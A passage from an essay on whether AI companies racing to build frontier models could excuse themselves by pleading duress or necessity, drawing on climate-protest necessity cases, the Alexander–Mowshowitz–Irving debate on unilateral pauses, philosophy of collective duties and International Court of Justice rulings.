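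Prosecutors pointed out Ward's admission at trial that lawful steps were available. He had said he was still taking them, but that "alone they are insufficient". The judges took this as evidence that the steps were ineffective, not as an admission that he had a reasonable alternative. They also thought it important that he had physically stopped some of the oil he was worried about. If his protest had been purely symbolic, they said, the trial judge could have excluded the evidence.

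Two years later the Washington Supreme Court went further in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). The Reverend George Taylor had protested against coal and oil trains, written to legislators and used the state's procedure for citizens to propose laws. In September 2016 he stood on a railway line in Spokane and refused to leave. The Washington Court of Appeals held in *State of Washington v. Spokane County Dist. Court* that he could not plead necessity because he had reasonable legal alternatives. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and said that an alternative that has "repeatedly failed when attempted" is not a reasonable one.

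The judges argued that if a theoretical alternative were enough to defeat the defence, a hiker who broke into a cabin during a snowstorm would have none, since he could have lobbied for an exception to the trespass law. They held only that Taylor was entitled to put his case to a jury, not that his efforts had been sufficient. Climate Case Chart's *State v. Ward* records a claim that the decision made Washington the first state to affirm a climate activist's right to offer the defence.

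### Whether a company can be held to the same standard

Suppose a developer says that its rivals leave it no choice, and that only a law binding all of them would relieve the pressure. Under *Schoon*, it always has a lawful alternative, which is to ask for that law. If having that alternative rules out the defense for three protesters in Tucson, it should also rule it out for a company whose executives can meet legislators, testify, hire lobbyists and explain the technology to the people drafting the rules.

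The Washington cases lead to the more moderate conclusion that a company would have to show it had sought regulation and failed, or had no time to seek it. Greater access makes that harder to show, because a request from a leading AI company is more likely to succeed than a letter from a clergyman in Spokane. The company could still regain its excuse by asking in earnest and failing. Under *Schoon*, a failed request would never restore the excuse, because legislators might always change their minds.

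A developer's lawyers would reply that *Schoon* concerned people who broke the law to oppose a policy that elected representatives had chosen. The judges did not want protesters to use a criminal trial to reopen a decision they had lost in Congress. A company that trains a large model is usually breaking no law and defying no vote. The harm the protesters complained of was also a government policy, which Congress could end by itself, while the developer fears what its rivals will build, and some of those rivals are beyond the reach of Congress. The judges themselves said in the Ninth Circuit's amended opinion that political action will not always be an alternative when protesters are trying to prevent a concrete harm.

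This reply defeats the strongest version of the argument. *Schoon* does not show that the mere possibility of legislation removes a company's excuse, and judges' special deference to Congress is a poor reason to blame a company that has not defied anyone. The Washington approach is better for moral judgement because it depends on what a person could reasonably have expected from asking. Judges in duress cases assess the option of going to the police in the same way.

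But the reply doesn't help a company that never asked the authorities to act. The Washington judges let Ward and Taylor present their defense because they had spent years on lawful efforts before breaking the law. A company that objects that *Schoon* ignores the chances of success has to address its own chances, and its record of asking would be the best evidence. It also could not rely on evidence of industry influence, as Ward did, if it had helped create that influence.

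Ward's case also differs from a developer's because he both closed the valve and lobbied to reduce the burning of oil. A developer that builds powerful models while asking for limits on them adds to the pressure it wants the government to relieve. This would be a separate difficulty under Washington law, which requires a defendant to show that he did not bring about the threatened harm himself.

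## Whether a developer could simply stop

Getting a government to pass a law that binds every developer can take years, and the government may refuse. But a developer could stop training its next model this week without anyone's permission, and that option is too obvious for its executives to have overlooked. Whether stopping counts as an escape depends on the threat the developer pleads.

### Losing business and losing to a careless rival

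A developer might fear for its business. If it stops training new models, customers will go to competitors with better ones, investors will sell and researchers will leave. Stopping causes the loss that the developer fears, so strictly speaking it is not a way out of the threat.

That point doesn't help the developer. Suppose the man with the heroin had threatened to get the courier sacked, and she could keep her job only by making the delivery. Hardly anyone would excuse her. Her defence would fail even though she had no escape route, because losing her job is too small a harm to excuse the crime, and she should have put up with it. A company that pleads commercial pressure is in much the same position. It stands to lose far more than a courier's wages, and its collapse would hurt employees as well as executives, but the company itself says its models might do even greater harm.

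The commercial loss may also fall well short of collapse, because a developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that American laboratories would lose revenue in a nationwide slowdown, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. A company that stopped alone would probably lose more, since its customers could switch to an American competitor.

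A developer might instead fear that stopping may endanger the public by letting a careless rival take the lead. Anthropic made this point in a June 2026 report, which Hahn quotes in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". On this account, stopping gives the developer no way out, just as refusing gave none to the courier whose brother was under threat.

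The comparison holds only under certain conditions. The courier's delivery keeps her brother safe, but a developer's next model doesn't prevent a careless rival from building its own. At best, the careful developer gets there first and uses the time well. A developer in fourth place has no lead to hand to a rival by stopping, although it might argue that the frontier needs as many careful companies as possible. The comparison also fails if the rival is no worse than the developer.

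Most companies presumably feel both pressures, which makes it tempting to plead the danger to the public while acting on the danger to the business. One test is whether the developer would race just as hard if a company it considered equally careful were about to overtake it. If so, fear of careless rivals is not its reason for racing.

### "Someone else will do it"

Developers often make the simpler argument that others would build the same systems anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He observed that most people are reluctant to take the argument very seriously when they look at particular cases. Yet he thought it very hard to rebut, especially for anyone who believes that moral decisions should depend mainly or entirely on consequences.

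Suppose a minister must decide whether to license a sale of rifles to a dictator. If she refuses, another country will sell him the same rifles at the same price, he will shoot the same people, and some factory workers will lose their jobs. If only consequences matter, she seems to have a reason to approve the sale and none to refuse it.

Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and says politicians commonly use it. He replies that it often fails on its own terms, because sales to oppressive regimes often leave the victims worse off than they would otherwise have been. The argument assumes a perfect replacement, which is a strong assumption. Another supplier might take longer, charge more or have fewer rifles to sell. Similarly, a company that says others would build the same model "nearly as fast", as Amodei put it, concedes that its own work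 makes the model arrive sooner, and a few months might matter a good deal to people trying to prepare for it.

Glover also considered acts whose effects seem too small to matter. In his best-known example, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) lists among the key points of a class on the essay, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat baked beans. First, each bandit takes one villager's lunch and plainly harms somebody. To avoid this, they then return and each take a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the plates are empty. Glover answers with the principle of divisibility, which holds that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, even if nobody can perceive that share.

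The principle applies well to the pressure that developers put on one another. If five companies together make it hard for any of them to slow down, none can dismiss its own contribution as nothing. The principle is less useful against a developer's claim that others would fully replace it if it stopped. If a spare bandit would eat every bean that another left behind, one bandit going home would leave the villagers no better fed.

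Fairness is one reason someone might still think that he ought to go home. Glover distinguished a person who stops helping to push a car, making the others push harder, from a person who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) gives the reply that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it makes no difference to anyone. That reply would count against a developer that carried on while its rivals held back. It has less force before any of them has held back, because there is no joint effort yet in which the developer could fail to do its part.

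Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* takes a harder line. In repressive regimes, almost any torturer could truthfully say that somebody else would have done the work, but that does not make torture permissible. The article allows that people who faced punishment or death if they refused deserve some sympathy, but it counts the threat as an excuse at most, not a justification. Any excuse the torturer has comes from the threat to him, and the availability of other torturers does not strengthen it.

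Developers also cannot easily combine the argument that "someone else will do it" with the fear of a careless rival. If another company would build the same system just as soon and just as carefully, the public loses nothing when the first company stops, so stopping would be pointless but safe. To show that stopping is unsafe, the developer has to argue that its replacement would be worse, and then it can no longer claim that its own conduct makes no difference.

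### Alexander, Mowshowitz and Irving

In the autumn of 2026, several writers who worry about AI disagreed about whether companies should stop even if others continue. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started the dispute with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In the passage Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, Alexander defines it as the view that stopping alone and raising the alarm is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". According to this view, companies that take the dangers seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, their employees should resign, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

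Alexander does support a global pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that China and the United States pause together, and an opponent keeps complaining that China will race ahead if America pauses alone. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander now calls the push for a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so people should work for it while keeping Plan C in good order. If the most safety-minded companies stopped and their most worried staff resigned, little of Plan C would be left.

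Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, described Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, companies that take alignment (making AI systems act on human values) seriously race now to widen their lead over companies that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and use the lead to make one system as safe as they can. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Buterin argued that this is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing, because in both the good side must build the dangerous thing first. He prefers methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, but any company that thinks well of itself can use Plan C's reasoning.

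Alexander answered that he favours bargaining too. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces part of his answer, in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one. So even a prominent opponent of stopping alone puts joint action first, and a developer that cites his argument cannot use it to explain why it never sought an agreement.

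Mowshowitz's objection starts from the premise that the work is wrong. He says that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. He adds that he is not a deontologist (someone who judges acts by moral rules rather than only by their results), but that racing to superintelligence under present conditions seems "rather deontologically evil". He allows that someone might decide to do it anyway after weighing the costs and benefits, provided they don't pretend that it is innocent. He rejects the argument that an evil act is fine because somebody else would do it.

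Mowshowitz's position is therefore a strong presumption against building rather than an absolute ban, so anyone who builds needs an excuse. Alexander treats racing more as the least bad choice if a global pause fails, which is closer to a justification.

They also disagree about the odds. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks that a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 per cent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is less certain than Habryka that the plan would fail, but he thinks that any of several problems, including poor execution inside the companies, could make catastrophe more than 90 per cent likely. The odds matter to the excuse because, if a careful developer would probably lose control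 of its system too, its lead protects the public much less than the developer claims, and it gives up less by stopping.

Mowshowitz partly agrees with Alexander that stopping would damage Plan C. He accepts that Plan C would suffer if every worried company and employee strictly followed SURA, but he doubts that one more resignation or one more company slowing down would harm it. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C.

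On 3 November, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, complained in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a version of stopping that has no plan for rivals who carry on. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and says it would like to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen the definition. It moves staff to alignment and to its products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

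Irving also disputed the game-theoretic argument that a conditional pause is easier to obtain than a unilateral one. According to that argument, a company willing to stop whatever its rivals do should also be willing to stop if they do. Irving replied that a conditional pause requires a company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence. A board can order its own staff to stop a training run, but it may find it much harder to decide whether three competitors have really stopped theirs.

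Irving's own plan doesn't remove this difficulty, since somebody still has to judge whether the others have followed before training resumes. But at least one company has stopped training in the meantime, whereas under a conditional pause they all keep training while they argue over the evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticized an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same as one "that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would never slow down.

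### Whether a pause with a built-in end is safe

Irving's plan is the most promising reply to the claim that stopping is unsafe. A developer can hardly say that it did not know of the option, since the companies already employ people who could design a pause, and Irving's post describes one. The plan also looks reasonable to ask of a company, which would keep its products, its customers and most of its staff. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work when it delayed a training run, so the reassignment, at least, is practicable. The remaining questions are whether the pause is safe for the public and whether it would do anything about the threat.

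The best argument that stopping is safe is that a developer with a large enough lead would keep it. Suppose a careful developer is sixteen weeks ahead of a careless one and stops for six. Even if the rival works at full speed and the developer makes no progress, the developer is still ten weeks ahead when it resumes. The rival never takes the lead, so the harm that was supposed to make stopping unsafe never occurs. The developer could lose less than six weeks of its lead, because a rival that learns from the leader has less to copy during a pause. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about six or seven months, and would trail by thirteen or fourteen if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American advances, for instance by training on the output of American models.

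That last benefit would be weaker for a company that paused alone. ChinaTalk's estimates concern a slowdown by all the American laboratories, and if only one stopped, Chinese laboratories could keep copying the others. The arithmetic doesn't depend on this benefit, though.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it unlikely that even a general halt to AI development would become permanent, and compares some people's fear that it would to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. The risk is lower still for a single company's temporary pause, because the company has said in advance what would make it start again.

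The strongest argument against pausing begins with a shorter lead. If the careless rival is only three weeks behind, a six-week pause puts it three weeks ahead. If AI systems are beginning to speed up AI research, a few weeks' delay at the wrong moment could also set the developer back by more than a few weeks of progress. Under Plan C, the careful companies mean to use their lead for safety work at the most dangerous point. A company that uses six weeks of it now on a pause that nobody joins will have six fewer weeks then. Its staff's alignment work during the pause makes up for some of this, but not necessarily all, because some problems may only appear in more capable models.

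A rival that knows the pause will end if nobody joins it can also simply wait and gain six weeks on the leader. A longer pause would be harder to ignore because it would put more pressure on the rival's managers, employees and government to respond, but it would also use up more of the lead and so be harder to defend as safe.

Rivals also have to believe that the pause is happening. The critic at Tech Trenches objected to Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company could check either the original date or the new one, and because Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready to resume. Irving's pause is open to much the same objection, since the company would at first define it for itself. A company can reduce the problem by letting in outside inspectors and publishing its conditions for resuming, or by binding itself in a contract. Those conditions should also cover what happens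 if everybody joins the pause. In response to Anthropic's call for a worldwide pause, Hahn asked what alignment research would have to achieve before development could safely resume. Irving's company has a plan for when nobody follows, but it would still need to answer Hahn's question if everybody did.

On balance, the built-in end answers the safety objection for a developer whose lead is clearly longer than the pause, because stopping for six weeks would not have put a careless rival in front. For a developer in a close race, the objection still holds, at least if the developer has good reason to think the rival much more dangerous and its own systems fairly safe. Most outsiders can't tell which position a given company is in, because they don't know what it or its rivals have in their laboratories. The company knows more, and if it wants to plead that even a short pause was too dangerous,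 it should be able to say roughly how long its lead is and how much of that lead the pause would have used up.

A developer that tells investors it is comfortably ahead needs to explain why it also tells critics it cannot spare six weeks.

Even a safe pause might not remove the threat. During the pause, the developer is not adding to the danger by training more capable models, but a careless rival keeps working, and the pressure ends only if that rival stops or somebody stops it. In this respect, a trial pause is more like walking into the police station to ask for help than like leaving through the unlocked door. The developer can ask by itself and limit what it loses by doing so, but it needs other people to help end the threat.

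## Whether a way out that needs rivals' cooperation is available

A trial pause, an industry agreement, a law or a treaty can end the threat only if someone other than the developer also acts. The courier, by contrast, could have reached the unlocked door or the police station by herself. We can start to test whether the escape condition can cover a way out that requires cooperation by considering a case in which nobody can escape alone.

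Suppose a gang locks two strangers, Marta and Joel, in a cellar and orders them to pack fake heart pills that will kill some of the people who take them. The gang will break the hands of anyone who refuses. Every night the guards leave for an hour. A heavy door leads to the street, but it opens only if two people push it together. Marta and Joel both know this, and they sit close enough to whisper. They pack pills for a week and neither mentions the door. After the police raid the cellar, both plead duress, and each truthfully says that they couldn't have opened the door alone.

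Three things might have been available to Marta:

- the joint escape, in which she and Joel push the door open;
- an attempt to arrange the escape, by asking Joel to push with her;
- an attempt with a fair chance of success.

She could not carry out the joint escape alone, because it needed Joel's strength as well as hers, but she could attempt it just by whispering to him. Whether the attempt had a fair chance depended on Joel, and she had reason to hope because he faced the same threat and had the same reasons to leave. If being unable to escape alone is enough for an excuse, then both of them are excused for a week of deadly work that a short conversation might have ended.

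Now suppose Marta asked on the first night and Joel refused. She has tried, and his choice keeps the door shut, so she has a good claim to be excused and he does not. But his refusal may not excuse her for the whole week. If he refused because he thought a guard was outside, and Marta later hears the guard drive away, she has a reason to ask again.

If Marta knows that Joel is a liar, it matters how much his lies could harm her. He might promise to push and then stay on his stool, but she would lose very little. If he is likely to tell the guards, she could lose the use of her hands for asking, so the attempt is not safe. And if a thick wall keeps Joel from hearing her, she cannot even try, unless a reasonable person would have thought of knocking on the pipes at some point in seven days.

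### When everyone is unwilling

Marta and Joel might each say that the other would never have pushed. In *Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?*, Robert Goodin (2012) considered whether people can excuse one another in this way.

1. Nobody has an excuse for failing to do what he ought to do merely because he is unwilling to do it.
2. If others are unwilling to play a necessary part in something you all ought to do, their unwillingness excuses you, provided you were genuinely willing to play your part if they played theirs.

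When everyone is unwilling, nobody meets the proviso in the second premise, so they cannot all excuse one another. By this test, a developer can use its rivals' unwillingness to slow down as an excuse only if it was itself willing to do so if they did.

The proviso applies even if Joel would have refused whatever Marta said, so that her own unwillingness made no difference to whether the door opened. This is because an excuse has to explain why the person acted as she did. A courier who was going to deliver the heroin for money anyway cannot plead a threat that made no difference to her. Similarly, if Marta would have stayed on her stool even with Joel waiting at the door, his unwillingness is not what stopped her.

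Goodin's test is harder to apply when both captives are secretly willing to push but each wrongly thinks the other is not. Neither has an unwilling partner to blame, and either could have found this out by asking the other.

### Being ready to cooperate

Two people can also fail to reach the best outcome even when each does the best thing available given what the other is doing. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) gives the example of Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or leave it alone. The numbers in the table measure how good the outcome is for everyone.

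| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. If only one of them pushed, the outcome would fall from 6 to 0, so each is doing the right thing according to act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Yet they get 6 when they could have had 10 if both pushed. Under a rule that each person should do whatever would be best if everyone did it, Whiff would push even if Poof was certain not to, and they would get 0.

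Regan wanted a theory that avoids both mistakes. He called a theory "adaptable" if the people who satisfy it, however many they are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about the book, explains that he proved no theory can be adaptable if it prescribes only outward acts, such as pushing or not pushing.

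The two-button case shows why. Suppose an adaptable theory judges only outward acts and always leaves each person some way of satisfying it. If Poof is not pushing, Whiff cannot satisfy the theory by pushing, because that gives 0 when not pushing would give 6, so Whiff must satisfy it by not pushing. For the same reason, Poof must satisfy it by not pushing if Whiff is not pushing. But then both satisfy the theory when neither pushes, and together they produce 6 instead of 10, so the theory is not adaptable.

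Regan concluded that people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible, given how everyone else behaves. Each person has to be ready to join in, find out who else is ready, and then do her part in the best plan for that group. This would have required Marta to find out whether Joel was ready before she settled for packing pills, but not to spend the night shoving at the door alone. A developer that sincerely says it would slow down if its rivals did is ready to join in, but it still has to find out whether they are ready too.

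However, readiness is hard to see and easy to fake. Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, pointed out that Regan deals only with "fully objective" theories, under which a person's duties do not depend on her possibly mistaken beliefs. The law of duress does depend on beliefs, or at least on what a reasonable person would have believed. Marta cannot read Joel's mind, and each of them might wait all week for the other to show willing. Regan's argument therefore cannot prove that she had a duty to push, but it does give her a reason to speak first, since neither will get a sign if both wait for one.

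### Duties to bring a group together

Marta and Joel were strangers, which makes it hard to say who had a duty to open the door. Stephanie Collins (2013) set out the problem in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*. Only moral agents can have duties to act, and a group is a moral agent only if it has enough structure. Marta and Joel had no such structure, so as a pair they had no duty to open the door. Neither of them could have had a duty to open it alone, because nobody can have a duty to do what she is unable to do. It seems, then, that nobody failed in a duty.

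Collins answers that individuals can have "collectivisation duties", or duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Collins (2019) later argued in *Beyond individualism* that individuals also have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. Competing AI companies are in much the same position as the strangers, since no organisation speaks for all of them or can order them all to stop.

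Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, saw a regress in duties to help form a group. No one can form a group alone, so forming one is itself a joint action. Suppose Marta has to help form a group only if she reasonably believes that Joel will help too. Then perhaps she must first get him to help, and before that make herself able to get him to help, and so on. The regress ends only when she believes that he will do his share.

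The regress is much less of a problem for a duty to signal. Marta can whisper, "Will you push if I do?" without the other man's cooperation, no matter what she expects him to say. His answer then gives her evidence about whether to go further.

Another doubt is whether Marta has a duty to recruit Joel. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm, Goodin held that we have a duty to let others do their duty, but no general duty to help them do it. But Marta needs Joel in order to do her own duty, which is to stop packing poison, so she would not be recruiting him only to help him do his. The duty to let others do theirs also counts against a developer whose speed makes it harder for a more cautious rival to slow down.

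In *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle* (2021), Schwenkenbecher argues that two or more individuals can directly share an obligation, which amounts to more than a duty on each to contribute. They may also be responsible for coordinating their efforts and acquiring the knowledge they need as a group. According to *Knowing When We Have Collective Moral Obligations*, from the same book, people have such a duty when they face a morally significant problem that they can solve together but not separately, and conscientious reflection leads enough of them to believe that some joint option is morally best. According to *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, each then has a duty to establish and promote the joint effort, and they can be jointly to blame if all of them defect.

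The condition about belief looks like a loophole, because a developer could escape the shared duty by persuading itself that racing is best. Reflection that always favours the company's revenue is hardly conscientious, but some people at the companies may have thought hard and still believe that a joint slowdown would be a mistake. If enough of them do, Schwenkenbecher's duty does not arise. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" provide some evidence that this belief is not so widespread, though they asked only for the means to slow down later, if necessary.

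### When a joint action is possible

Lawford-Smith's main example involves an existing group, four men who run a furniture removal company. They drop a piano in a stairwell and trap a child, who will die unless all four lift the piano. Each man has a duty to take his share of the weight, adjusted for his strength, unless he reasonably believes that at least one of the others will not take his. A man who stubbornly refuses to believe the others will help, while all three are crouching at their corners, has no such excuse. She also counts persuading the others as part of each man's share.

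Taken literally, this excuses people too soon. A man who believes that someone will refuse is released from his whole share, including persuasion, so he loses the duty to persuade when persuasion is most needed. Lawford-Smith partly repairs this by allowing that he may still have duties to encourage the others, as an individual and not as a member of the company. In the cellar that would be the more important duty, since Marta's only reason to believe that Joel will stay on his stool might be that nobody has asked him to get up.

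She also considers members who agree that none of them will act. Each then has excellent evidence that the others will do nothing, so none is to blame for not lifting, though all are to blame for the agreement. Rivals can reach a similar position without conspiring. If every developer announces that nobody will ever slow down, each can cite the others' announcements as evidence, including announcements it helped to provoke.

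The condition about other people's behaviour does not apply to every joint task. If each additional person pushing eased the child's pain a little, everyone would have to push, whatever the others did. If any four of eight people could lift the piano, a person could stand back only when she reasonably believed that enough others were lifting. An AI slowdown might resemble any of these cases. A developer that can reduce the danger a little by slowing down alone cannot use its rivals' refusal as a reason to do nothing. If a slowdown would work with only the three or four leading companies, a refusal by a company outside that group does not excuse those in it. A single company's definite refusal releases the rest only if every company is needed.

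Lawford-Smith tests whether a group can do something by asking whether each member can do their part, and she takes a realistic view of "can". She concludes that the German army could not have overthrown Hitler, contrary to what people sometimes say, because its soldiers could not, for practical purposes, do their parts. Informers were everywhere, and a soldier who began looking for fellow plotters would probably have confided in one and been killed. An executive who proposes a joint slowdown to a rival may face objections from the company's lawyers, but not a comparable danger.

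### Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Danube

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice considered a plea of necessity from a state that was still negotiating with its neighbour when it acted. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its part of the work and then abandoned the dam at Nagymaros. It pleaded a "state of ecological necessity", saying that the project endangered the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The court held that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend or abandon the work.

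They applied a test from draft articles by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law. The final version is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Under that article, a state can plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if

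- the breach was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

The plea also fails if the obligation rules it out or if the state contributed to the emergency. The commentary says the contribution has to be substantial, not incidental.

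The International Court of Justice applied a draft that said "only means" where the final text says "only way". The judges accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest, but found that the dangers were uncertain and not imminent, and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. It could have tipped gravel into the river to protect the riverbed, or treated river water for Budapest to drink, and neither needed anyone's agreement. The judges said it did not matter that treating the water would have cost more.

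The judges added that Hungary and Czechoslovakia were still negotiating, and that the talks might have produced a revised project and later deadlines without Hungary having to abandon the work. The two prime ministers had met in July 1989 without result, and a meeting on 26 October had ended without agreement. The next day Hungary decided to abandon the Nagymaros dam. Three days after that, Czechoslovakia offered to negotiate environmental guarantees and to put the Nagymaros deadlines back by 15 months if Hungary immediately began preparatory work further upstream. The judges still counted the negotiations against Hungary, even though any solution from them would have needed Czechoslovakia's consent.

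This was only an additional point, and Hungary would probably have lost without it. The International Law Commission was more explicit in its commentary on Article 25, which says that a "way" may include "cooperative action with other States" as well as what a state can do alone. One example is conservation measures agreed through a regional fisheries body. A lawful alternative counts even if it is "more costly or less convenient". International lawyers have therefore accepted that a route needing someone else's cooperation can defeat a plea of necessity.

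The commentary also describes an earlier dispute in which Russia acted alone and offered to negotiate. In 1893 it banned seal hunting in part of the high seas because hunters threatened to exterminate a seal population and the season was about to begin. Its foreign minister called the ban provisional and told the British ambassador that Russia was willing to agree on a longer-term settlement. Russia had a better case for acting before talks finished than a state that could have waited for them.

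Article 25 applies to states, not companies, and "only way" is stricter than the "reasonable" alternative in the criminal cases. Hungary's breach was also to stop work it considered dangerous, whereas a developer needs an excuse for continuing. The case supports the narrower point that a plea of necessity can fail partly because a joint solution was still possible. Czechoslovakia built a substitute dam on its own territory, and the International Court of Justice held that putting it into operation in 1992 without Hungary's consent was also unlawful, on grounds other than necessity. The court then told Hungary and Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor in the dispute, to negotiate in good faith.

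### From one rival to a foreign state

The simplest way for a developer to seek coordination is to approach a single rival. One chief executive can write to another, and only one company has to agree. A developer worried about competition law can first ask the authorities what it may discuss. But an agreement between two companies leaves the rest racing, so it relieves only part of the pressure unless those two are well ahead.

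An agreement among all the rivals would relieve more of the pressure but is harder to get. If a developer needed five companies to agree, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. In practice, the companies would influence one another's decisions. A company that refuses because it expects the others to refuse may change its mind after the first two accept, which is a reason for one of them to go first.

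A law depends on people outside the industry, whom a developer can influence but not control. Unlike an agreement, however, a law can bind a company that would have refused to cooperate. A developer with one stubborn domestic rival might therefore have a better chance of getting a law passed than of getting the whole industry to agree, even though the government is further from its control.

A treaty is the most remote of these routes. A company cannot sign one, so it has to persuade its own government to persuade another. It can still try, by asking publicly and offering technical help, but the joint escape then depends on at least two governments and on the companies they would have to restrain.

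A developer has less control over the outcome at each step from seeking one rival's cooperation to seeking a foreign state's. It can still try at every step, though less directly, and the chance of success does not fall steadily. The routes that depend on more people would also usually remove more of the threat. Even if the Chinese government would reject a treaty, a competitor in San Francisco might still agree to coordinate. Developers sometimes overlook this by going straight to the foreign state, where their excuse is strongest, and treating its likely refusal as settling the whole question. If much of the pressure on an American company comes from other American companies, coordinating with them could relieve much of it without a treaty.

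### Whether an attempt is an escape

Marta's lawyer could object that this confuses asking with escaping. The escape condition is about ways of avoiding both the harm and the wrong. After Marta whispers to Joel, the door is still shut, and the guards will still come back and break her hands if she refuses to work. She has neither escaped nor made the threat ineffective, in the words of the Quebec judge whom the Supreme Court of Canada quoted.

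The courier's way out at the police station also depends on other people, who would still have to protect her brother. She still loses her excuse if she drives past without a good reason, because someone who could ask for help with a reasonable hope of getting it had a real choice. Marta loses her excuse because she did not try. If she had asked Joel properly and he had refused, his refusal would not count against her.

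This reply works only if the attempt would have been genuine and had some prospect of success, and both conditions need working out. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that Marta loses her excuse even if Joel would certainly have refused, as long as she had no way of knowing that. The modified objective standard leads to this result because it depends on what a reasonable person would have expected at the time. Similarly, a courier who drives past the police station cannot rely on the later discovery that the gang was paying the officers if she had no reason to suspect it. One might still blame Marta less for the deaths than if Joel would have agreed, since asking him would not have prevented them. That seems fair, but it does not restore her excuse, because the fact that Joel would have refused was not her reason for packing the pills.

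The timing of the attempt also matters. If Marta first whispers to Joel on the seventh night and he refuses, she may have an excuse for the pills she packs afterwards. His refusal does not excuse the first six nights, when she could have asked him but did not. A developer that races for years before seriously proposing a joint slowdown is in the same position. Its rivals' refusal may excuse the next model it builds, but not the ones it has already built.

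## What a good-faith attempt at agreement requires

Marta could have made her attempt by whispering one sentence. It is harder to tell whether a company has sought agreement, because its chief executive can call for a joint slowdown in a dozen interviews without asking any rival to do anything. Judges and labour officials have had to decide whether governments and employers sought agreement as they claimed, and have developed tests for this.

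### Duties to try and duties to succeed

Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result. A surgeon has an obligation of conduct, so if she treats her patient carefully, she has done her duty even if he dies. A builder who promised to finish a house by June has an obligation of result, and he has broken his promise if the house is not finished by then, however hard he worked.

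The International Court of Justice (ICJ, 2025) used this distinction in an advisory opinion on climate change. Under the Paris Agreement, states have an obligation of result to prepare, communicate and maintain national climate plans. They also have obligations of conduct, which the ICJ said a state meets if it has exercised due diligence and "employed best efforts". This standard is demanding because a state acts wrongfully if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, as *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, a guide to the opinion by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains.

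A developer cannot have a duty to reach an agreement, since its rivals may refuse. But it controls whether it writes down its terms, sends them to its rivals and replies to theirs, much as a state controls whether it submits a climate plan. A developer that has never drafted a proposal can hardly claim to have tried its best to reach an agreement.

The ICJ (1996) went further for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. The court advised that this obligation "goes beyond that of a mere obligation of conduct", because the states had to achieve disarmament through negotiation. The judges agreed unanimously in the final paragraph, reprinted in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), that states must also "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations.

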